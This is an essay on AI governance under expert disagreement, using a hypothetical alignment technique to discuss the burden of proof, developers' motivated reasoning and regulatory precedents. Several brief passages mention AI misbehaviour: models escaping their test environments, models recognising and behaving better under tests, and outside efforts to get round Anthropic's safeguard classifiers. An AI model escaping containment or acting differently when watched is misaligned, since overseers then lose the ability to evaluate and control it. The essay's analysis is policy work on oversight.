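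Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including sharing evidence and voting. Members of the group can also demand a bigger margin before acting, which they can do without talking to each other. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should act whenever the step looks better than doing nothing, but each person in a group of four should act only if it beats doing nothing by at least one standard deviation of the typical error. A developer could ask itself whether it would still trust T after learning that the other four companies had looked at it and decided against it.

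*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people wrongly see the unilateralist's curse as a flaw inherent in all agents. This seems right, since agents who allow for their own fallibility can avoid much of it. But a developer that expects a rival to take its customers has little reason to make that allowance.

Another objection is that much progress began with people who defied their peers. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses the concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. One failure was that of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm.

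The historical average is a poor guide to T if the possible loss is 50 times the gain. The objection is stronger against a rule that all five developers must agree before anyone uses a technique. If T worked and each developer had an independent 20% chance of wrongly distrusting it, at least one would block it 67% of the time.

### Do people believe what suits them?

Bostrom and colleagues' model does not include self-interest. Psychologists and economists have tested whether self-interest makes the problem worse, but mostly in games played for small sums.

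In the best-known experiment, Dana, Weber and Kuang (*Exploiting moral wiggle room*, 2007) asked people to choose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and option B gave them $5 each. Spiekermann (*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, 2013) reports that 74% chose the fair option when they could see all the amounts.

The researchers then hid what the stranger would get. Option A still paid the chooser $6 and option B $5, but there was now an even chance that A, not B, gave the stranger $5. Choosers could click a button to find out for free. Even so, 44% didn't click, and 86% of those took the $6. Of those who clicked and learned that A would leave the stranger with $1, only 25% took the $6.

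Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result with a double-blind design that controlled for other explanations. In later experiments of this kind, about 40% of people typically avoided the information.

The closest equivalent for a developer is a test that it could run but doesn't. For T, that test would be a repeat of the six studies that worried the sceptics, to see whether the early fault has gone. A company that suspects it won't like the result may look for a respectable reason not to run the test, and it can cite expert disagreement.

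Spiekermann mentions a kinder interpretation, that some participants may sincerely think fairness requires a sacrifice only when the harm is certain. Some developers may similarly believe that a company needn't hold back until someone has demonstrated a danger.

But people may also choose principles that suit them. Spiekermann describes an experiment by the economist James Konow in which pairs of people stuffed the same number of envelopes, but one earned more per envelope for no good reason. The better-paid person then divided the joint earnings and kept 59% on average. Konow then asked the same people to divide money between two strangers in the same position, with nothing at stake for themselves. Of the participants whose choices Konow analysed, 39% favoured the better-paid stranger. A control group that had never divided its own earnings split the strangers' money equally.

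Some people seem to have talked themselves into a convenient rule and then applied it consistently. Spiekermann notes that they might just have identified with the stranger who resembled them. If they did adopt a convenient rule, the finding gives some reason to doubt that sincere developers will be impartial.

Other research bears more directly on how people read an expert report. In *Seeing what you want to see*, Dieckmann and colleagues (2017) ran two studies of how people interpret a range of numbers when nobody tells them which values are more likely. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one range was for the rise in average global temperature. People who accepted climate change were more inclined to think the middle or higher values were likelier, while people who doubted it were more inclined to favour the lower values or treat all of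 them as equally likely. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for differences in numerical skill and reasoning ability.

If the panel published only "20–80%" for T, a developer might therefore see a number near 80% and a campaigner one near 20%. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that the effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation plain, and that in one instance a graph "eliminated" it. The panel could print all 20 estimates as a chart, which would make it hard to imagine that most experts are near the top of the range, though a reader could still side with the eight who are.

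Other studies suggest that this kind of bias is far from universal. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) asked a representative sample of Americans to interpret a table of data. People read it more accurately when the answer suited their politics. But those with better numerical skills were more accurate whether or not the answer suited them, contrary to a popular theory that skilled people are just better at defending what they want to believe. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found no political bias in how Americans read figures about the pandemic.

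Readers sometimes play down the extremes of a range of expert views instead of picking one. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which people read climate forecasts from experts who were imprecise, in conflict or both. Readers moved the ends of the range towards the middle. When the experts were both imprecise and in conflict, the typical reader's range was about a third narrower than the experts' actual range.

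These studies found that some people sometimes believe what suits them. None of the studies tested company executives, who have lawyers, boards and much more money at stake. But even this modest tendency matters if one mistaken developer out of five is enough to cause the harm.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Fear of a common disaster might still hold developers back. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on up to 20 poker chips, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Each chip bought paid every group member 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, everyone in it lost a large sum. Before buying, the students could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

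| What the students knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| They needed 150 chips and would otherwise lose €15 each | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| They needed 150 chips and would otherwise lose €10 to €20 each | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| They needed somewhere from 100 to 200 chips and would otherwise lose €15 each | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both the number of chips and the size of the loss were uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 |

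Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made no significant difference. But when groups didn't know the threshold for disaster, 16 of the 20 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at most a 20% chance.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), the same two researchers explain why and test how much uncertainty is too much. Suppose everyone else is doing their share. A student who buys one more €1 chip gets 5 cents back, so the chip costs a net 95 cents. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range R chips wide, not buying the chip raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. The chip is worth buying only if 15/R is more than 0.95, so R must be below about 15.8.

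A further experiment with 500 students fitted the prediction well. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four groups out of ten guaranteed that they would avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the threshold lay between 140 and 160, every group failed.

For T, the threshold might be the level of capability at which the technique stops working. The sceptics expect the next generation of models to cross it, while the optimists expect T to keep working at least that long. With a range that wide, shared fear won't restrain developers much if they behave like the students. Research that narrows the range a little may have no effect for years and then a large effect near the dividing line. Knowing when T would fail could do more for cooperation than knowing how bad the failure would be.

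A panel that can't agree on any odds might make things even worse. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, groups did particularly badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities of its possible values. This condition is probably the closest laboratory version of "no consensus". Groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute.

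The experiments also give some reason to be cautious about relying on promises. In the 2012 study, 98% of the students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged when the threshold was certain, but 82% bought fewer when only the threshold was uncertain. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, and note that most such initiatives are voluntary.

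Students who play once for a few euros are only roughly comparable to companies. Developers deal with each other for years and can see what their rivals release, which should make cooperation easier. The students also bought many chips, when purely self-interested players would be expected to buy none, so fear of an uncertain threshold had some effect, though not enough.

### Citing the agency that suits

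Tobacco companies cited expert disagreement in defense of their product in the 1950s. In January 1954, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies placed an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that "there is no agreement among the authorities regarding what the cause is" and promised to fund research.

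Some respected scientists still doubted at the time that smoking caused lung cancer. But in 1964 the US Surgeon General's committee concluded that it did in men, and the tobacco companies kept calling the question open for decades. An executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1969 memo that "Doubt is our product".

The people who ran the tobacco companies may not have believed what they told the public. Three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured North American companies and laboratories in 1958, and reported that all but one of the people they met thought smoking caused lung cancer. Spiekermann distinguishes shaping one's own beliefs from shaping other people's, and the companies seem to have mostly shaped other people's. A better-worded report can help a developer that is fooling itself much more than it can stop one from fooling others.

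The tobacco companies also paid to prolong the disagreement. Glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, is a closer match for AI because official bodies reached different conclusions about it, and their disagreement didn't depend on an advertising campaign. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". The US Environmental Protection Agency also judged it unlikely to cause cancer.

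Monsanto, which made Roundup, cited the regulators, and so did Bayer after it bought Monsanto in 2018. Campaigners and cancer patients' lawyers cited the cancer agency.

The agencies had partly answered different questions. The cancer agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, without estimating how likely that is in ordinary use. It considered only publicly available studies, including studies of the commercial mixtures that farmers spray. The European authority assessed only glyphosate itself and also used unpublished studies from manufacturers. The agencies also disagreed about evidence they had both considered, including whether the animal experiments showed a cancer risk. A reader who saw only one side's quotation would not have learned why the agencies differed.

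According to the Rotman Institute of Philosophy's *Alternatives to Antagonism*, the science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz thinks this is normal. When causes and effects are complicated, "all uses of facts are selective", and people tend to question only the selections that lead to conclusions they dislike. Some selections are still better than others. The cancer agency's classification, for instance, is a poor guide to the danger of a weekend's gardening, and the European authority's finding doesn't cover every ingredient in the bottle.

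The Safety Report and the United Nations panel word the risk of losing control differently, so a developer could quote the first and a critic the second. No well-known study has examined whether AI developers do this. A researcher could find out fairly easily by collecting companies' risk reports and their submissions to governments and checking whether they quote both sides of each dispute. Until someone does, the claim that developers exploit these assessments rests on analogy with other industries.

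### What might restrain them

A panel's report may have little effect on what developers believe. A company testing T on its own models has results the panel has never seen, and its engineers will probably trust those results over the panel's estimate. That weakens step 4 of the argument. Relying on its own results could even be a good thing, because a company would find it hard to dismiss a failure in its own laboratory.

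But companies also have to persuade regulators, customers and their own staff, who mostly see the public report. Spiekermann describes an experiment in which 701 members of the public decided how to share either €1,000 or €3,000 with a stranger. If the stranger didn't know the total, someone with €3,000 could give €500 and pass it off as half of €1,000. When the stranger would learn the total, 2.6% of people said they would give exactly €500 out of €3,000, compared with 7.6% when the stranger wouldn't. A developer with a disappointing test result could similarly keep it private and cite the eight optimists.

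Contrary to the argument, developers sometimes treat missing evidence as a reason for caution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is evidence of restraint, but the companies still released the models, and adding a safeguard is usually a smaller sacrifice than delaying a release. It would be stronger evidence if a developer had given up a lead over its rivals because the experts were split.

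Hiding the panel's split and announcing that T doesn't work, as someone who accepts the argument might want, would probably backfire. Eight members would know that the announcement misrepresented them, and a developer with good results of its own would have good reason to publicise this. People would then trust the panel's next warning less, even if all 20 members agreed with it. But exposure may come too late to undo the damage. The unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons concealed who the doubters were in October 2002, and the war began five months later.

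Giving reasons for the split is a better answer. When a panel reports a disagreement without explaining it, readers supply their own explanation. *Why do scientists disagree?* distinguishes between explanations that blame the scientists, such as their interests or incompetence, and those that blame the difficulty of the subject. The researchers expected people's politics to influence which explanations they chose. A developer that wanted to use T could dismiss the sceptics by pointing out that two of the seven are working on a rival technique. This is harder if the panel has printed the sceptics' evidence.

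A developer that relies on an expert estimate is also bound by the reasons given for it. The optimists have written that they would lower their estimate from 80% to 40% if T's early fault were still there. A developer that has found the fault in its own tests can't honestly cite them for 80%, and at 40% it should hold back even if waiting means losing customers to a rival. If the fault is gone, the optimists' estimate rises to 84%, which is enough for the company's own decision but well below the 98% required for the public one.

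A developer could still decline to run the test, or run it and not report the result. No wording in the panel's report can prevent that, because the panel has no say in who must provide what evidence before T goes into a model.

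## What rules make a finding of "no consensus" count?

The people who write the rules for developers help decide what effect a finding of "no consensus" has. Their most important choice is the burden of proof, which sets who must show what before a decision goes their way. A government could let developers use an alignment technique unless somebody shows that it is unsafe, or forbid it until somebody shows that it is safe. A panel that reports "no consensus" has shown neither, so a developer can go ahead under the first rule but must stop under the second.

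The word "shown" also needs a definition. Suppose the government relies on a vote of the 20 experts on Technique T. Eight give the technique an 80% chance of working, five give it 50%, and seven give it 20%.

| Burden of proof | What counts as proof | Members who agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T may go ahead unless the panel shows that it is unsafe | Two-thirds (14) think failure at least as likely as success | 12 | T goes ahead |
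| T may go ahead unless the panel shows that it is unsafe | A majority (11) think failure at least as likely as success | 12 | T stops |
| T may go ahead only if the panel shows that it is safe | Two-thirds (14) put the chance of success at 80% or more | 8 | T stops |
| T may go ahead only if the panel shows that it is safe | A majority (11) think success at least as likely as failure | 13 | T goes ahead |

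If the standard of proof is low enough, the permissive rule stops T and the strict rule allows it. A minister's promise that developers will have to prove safety therefore means very little until the law states how strong the proof must be.

The burden of proof also affects the developer's incentive to test T. If T may go ahead unless 14 members object, the developer gains nothing by paying for the 4,000 tests that would show whether T's early fault has gone, and a bad result could stop it from using T. If T needs 14 votes in favour, the developer has a strong reason to pay for the tests.

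But a strict rule based on votes could make the tests pointless. A good result would raise the sceptics' estimate only to 40%, so even if it persuaded all five experts in the middle, T would have 13 votes at 80% or more, one fewer than the rule requires. The government could avoid this by naming a test result instead of a vote. For example, T might go into a model once it had failed in fewer than 1% of 2,000 tests that the finished model did not recognise. The experts would then argue about the 1% before anyone knew which threshold would favour their side.

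Real assessments depend on the burden of proof in the same way. In a letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, the directors of the AI Security Institute (2026) said there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could ensure the safety of more capable systems (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). That statement would be grounds for holding back the next generation of models under a strict rule, but grounds for more research under a permissive one.

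### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Some developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. They were applying a version of the strict rule to themselves. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 4 that May, explains the company's decision at length.

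Anthropic had already set a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public set of commitments. A model crosses it if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Any model that crosses the threshold must have stronger safeguards, called ASL-3.

The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need the safeguards. But it had improved on some proxy tasks for biological weapons work, so Anthropic decided to apply the safeguards to its next top model whether or not it had established that the model needed them. The company wanted them ready before they became compulsory, and wanted time to improve them.

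Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks. Some outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic still hadn't determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it activated the safeguards because it "could not rule out" the need for them.

The main safeguard is a set of separate AI models that read users' requests and Opus 4's answers in real time and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the block. To make the model harder to steal, Anthropic limits how much data can leave its systems.

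Anthropic set the threshold and judged both whether Opus 4 might have crossed it and whether the safeguards met Anthropic's own standard. The outside testers reported what they saw but made no decisions. Anthropic also decided alone that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, and it kept the right to remove the new safeguards if it later concluded they were unnecessary.

The rule still had an effect. Anthropic accepted extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests on evidence that a company under a permissive rule could have dismissed as inconclusive. But the release was never at risk because of the doubt, and the company had started preparing the safeguards before it tested Opus 4. The rule would face a harder test if caution meant delaying a model for six months.

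A rule like this also gives tentative findings practical effect. METR, for instance, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. That finding is enough to trigger a safeguard that applies until someone rules the danger out, but not one that applies only after someone proves the danger.

### Drugs and the ozone layer

Drug regulators have the longest experience of making applicants prove their case. A 1938 American law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but an application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days.

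The application was still pending in November 1961, when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because it was causing severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. Kelsey had not proved the drug was dangerous, and didn't have to. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to provide evidence that their drugs were safe and "substantial evidence" that they worked.

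Under the 1962 rule, disagreement among experts should count against the applicant, but somebody still has to decide what counts as substantial. Biogen ran two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, and only one suggested a benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether it was reasonable to treat that trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA still approved the drug the following June, because it reduced a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Three of the advisers then resigned, and Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

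The comparison with AI is limited because a drug company tests the same substance that it will sell, and a drug can't recognise a clinical trial and behave better during it. For T, the closest equivalent would be to test the finished model before anyone relies on it, using tests the model could not recognise. But the legal structure also suits AI. The applicant pays for the evidence, an agency with no stake in sales judges it, and silence from the agency doesn't count as permission.

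Governments dealt with damage to the ozone layer differently, by agreeing to limit the suspected chemicals before anyone had proved they were the cause. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. When 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs or natural air movements had caused the hole. Industrial countries nevertheless agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to review the limits at least every four years, and in 1990 they replaced the cut with a complete phase-out.

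DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had promised in 1975 to stop making them if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three US senators that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists led by NASA, reported that ozone had declined over much of the Northern Hemisphere and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out production.

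So a promise tied to evidence can eventually bind a company, even if the promise is worded as loosely as DuPont's. It also helped that the treaty was about to shrink the market for CFCs and that DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, which an AI developer may not have.

The negotiators in Montreal responded to a split with a measure between full permission and a ban. A government could treat T similarly by allowing it only in models with no access to the internet or to the company's own research systems, until the panel reports again on a fixed date.

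### What current rules do when evaluators disagree

In most places the developer's own view prevails. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new model. New York also requires published frameworks and reports, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. SB 53 requires these developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to hire evaluators or follow their advice. If METR thought a model too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed, the developer could still release it under SB 53 if its own framework allowed this.

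Under their frameworks, developers mostly settle disagreements inside the company. In OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, an internal advisory group makes recommendations on safeguards, but the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

Britain has no dedicated law on the most capable models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the AI Security Institute can't compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill. Members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warn in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The ten gaps they list in the British system include having no power to halt a release and no proof of safety beforehand.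 They want the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide how much risk society should accept.

Burnham hopes to fill some of these gaps internationally with a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will propose during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) outlines four proposed guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The outline has no rule for what happens if the experts disagree, or if they agree that a developer is failing. The AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, and those standards would be a good place for such a rule. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants this international agreement before it introduces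 a dedicated British law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a strict rule. Developers that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. But they write the criteria themselves, and the code doesn't seem to specify whose judgement counts if an outside evaluator disagrees. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the code calls for an interpretation that serves its purpose, with a focus on assessing and reducing risk. Following only the most favourable of several evaluators would probably be hard to reconcile with that purpose.

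Under the AI Act, the law behind the code, the European Commission can also tell a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". This standard suits a split panel well. Seven sceptics with evidence from six studies could plausibly meet it without having proved that T is unsafe, but a single objector with no evidence could not.

A deadline can decide what happens when evaluators disagree. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed American framework that would require an evaluation by a government agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before each release. The agency could not block a model, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This is close to the 1938 drug law, except that the FDA could object. Such a rule would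 give developers a reason to answer the agency's questions slowly, and evaluators who disagreed would be more likely to run out of time.

California may adopt stronger rules. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended independent testing at every stage of development and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a power could still place the burden of proof on either the state or the developer. If the state has to show that a model is dangerous,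 the model will usually stay on the market when an expert panel is split.

Who judges may matter as much as who bears the burden of proof. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release, modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Such a body could have better access and more expertise than a government agency, but its members would all gain from a lenient standard.

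### Does asking for evidence cause delay?

In September 2024, Newsom vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, and argued that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Two years later, after dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments, he proposed much of what the bill's supporters had wanted. This change can be read either as a sensible wait for evidence or as a delay that lost California two years.

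*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the best-developed case for the second reading. It argues that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much easier to measure than others. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986.

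They add that industries have often demanded more evidence in order to delay regulation, as in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

But a cautious scientist can use the same words as a cynical lobbyist, and the scientist may be right. Casper and colleagues accept that those who call for evidence-based AI policy are a diverse group, though they criticise one prominent article for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies.

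The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 others wrote that article in 2024. They wrote that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper and colleagues reply that this should depend on the kind of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process regulation limits how they do it, like a duty to print nutrition facts. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to introduce process rules now, because those rules produce the evidence.

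They list 15 such rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reporting. By their count, Britain had adopted only one as of February 2025, by setting up its AI Security Institute, and none of the seven jurisdictions they studied had fully adopted independent assessments.

Process rules would also help with a developer that would rather not know about its system's dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that follows this advice has a reason to leave T's early fault untested. It can't do that if the law requires it to run the 4,000 tests and keep a record.

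The two camps have since moved closer together. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and 19 co-authors asked how policy can speed up the gathering of evidence, and supported measures such as testing before release, greater transparency and protection for outside researchers. Bommasani also helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned after his veto. The report counts modelling, simulations and the history of other technologies as evidence, so a government can take a risk seriously before it causes harm. Bommasani and Casper both helped write the 2026 Safety Report, which warns that governments can act too early as well as too late.

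They still seem to differ over how much proof a costly restriction needs, and process rules alone can't settle that. If the tests on T found that the fault was gone, the optimists would be at 84% and the sceptics at 40%. The government would have better evidence, but the panel would still be split, and the government would still need to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*) want better evidence about AI's progress and effects, but they regard alignment as only one of many defences. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and attacks, the most neglected defence. Better cyberdefences are one way to strengthen it.

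When a government can't resolve a dispute, it can sometimes make its decision depend less on it by improving resilience, which in T's case means reducing the loss if the technique fails. If better defences cut society's loss from 50 times the gain to three times, the confidence needed to approve T falls from about 98% to 75%, which is below the eight optimists' estimate. If they cut the loss to a fifth of the gain, it falls to about 17%, and all 20 experts could approve T even though they disagree about it as much as before.

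Resilience works best against harms that a society can survive and repair. It is less useful against extreme forms of loss of control. Experts disagree about whether these are plausible, so a government that relied on resilience against them would be taking a side in the dispute.

### Would a strict rule backfire?

If a technique can't go ahead until experts agree, anyone who wants to stop it has a reason to keep them divided. Companies that sell brand-name drugs, for example, have raised doubts about cheaper generic versions in petitions to the FDA. The FDA has rejected most of these petitions, and in 2007 Congress changed the law to stop them from delaying approval.

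On the panel, two of the seven sceptics are developing a rival to T. Suppose T passes only if two-thirds of the members think it at least as likely to succeed as to fail. With 13 of 20 votes, or 65%, it falls short. Without those two members, it would have 13 of 18, or 72%, and pass. The two members may be sincere, but they shouldn't have a deciding vote. They could still submit their evidence.

Manufactured doubt helps whichever side wins when nothing is proved. Under a permissive rule, that side is usually the industry. The danger is probably greater there, because the industry has more money to spend on doubt than most of its critics. Either rule works better if a doubt counts only when its supporters name the evidence behind it and a test that would resolve it. If T passed the test, the burden of proof would move to the sceptics.

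The harm from blocking useful systems is harder to avoid. After 1962, some valuable medicines reached American patients years later than Europeans, and people who died waiting for them were much less visible than the victims of thalidomide. Kapoor and colleagues similarly criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They propose looking for faster ways to test drugs, which would shorten the delay without lowering the standard of proof.

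A strict rule can make people less safe if it applies only to new techniques. A developer barred from using T will train its next model with an older technique, which might be worse and less thoroughly tested. The rule should therefore apply to the finished model, whatever technique the developer used, or at least require a comparison between T and the alternative.

The standard could also depend on whether anyone can undo a mistake. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. It would make sense to demand more proof for an open-weight release, and to let a company try T on a small scale under close monitoring. Aducanumab shows the risk of such limited permission. The FDA approved the drug through a faster route for serious diseases, on condition that Biogen run another trial to confirm the benefit,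 but Biogen dropped the drug before completing the trial.

Developers worry most about the objection that a strict rule fails if one rival isn't bound by it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei wants laws that slow development at its most dangerous stage, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Under that promise, those who think AI is unsafe have to prove it, and Anthropic decides whether they have.

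OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

A rule that misses one rival can still do a lot of good. If each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of wrongly trusting T, a strict rule that binds four of them cuts the chance that anyone uses T by mistake from 67% to 20%. The improvement would be smaller if the fifth developer took the others' customers and grew more reckless, and a single failure might be enough for a catastrophe. Even so, this supports the suggestion in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with domestic regulation before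 an international agreement exists.

The negotiators in Montreal faced the same problem. Their treaty took effect only after it was ratified by at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, so no country had to act alone. Members also agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members. A country could similarly apply its AI rules to every model sold there, wherever the developer is based. This would give a foreign company a reason to prove that T works, but the rules would not cover a model that the company uses only internally or one that anybody can download.
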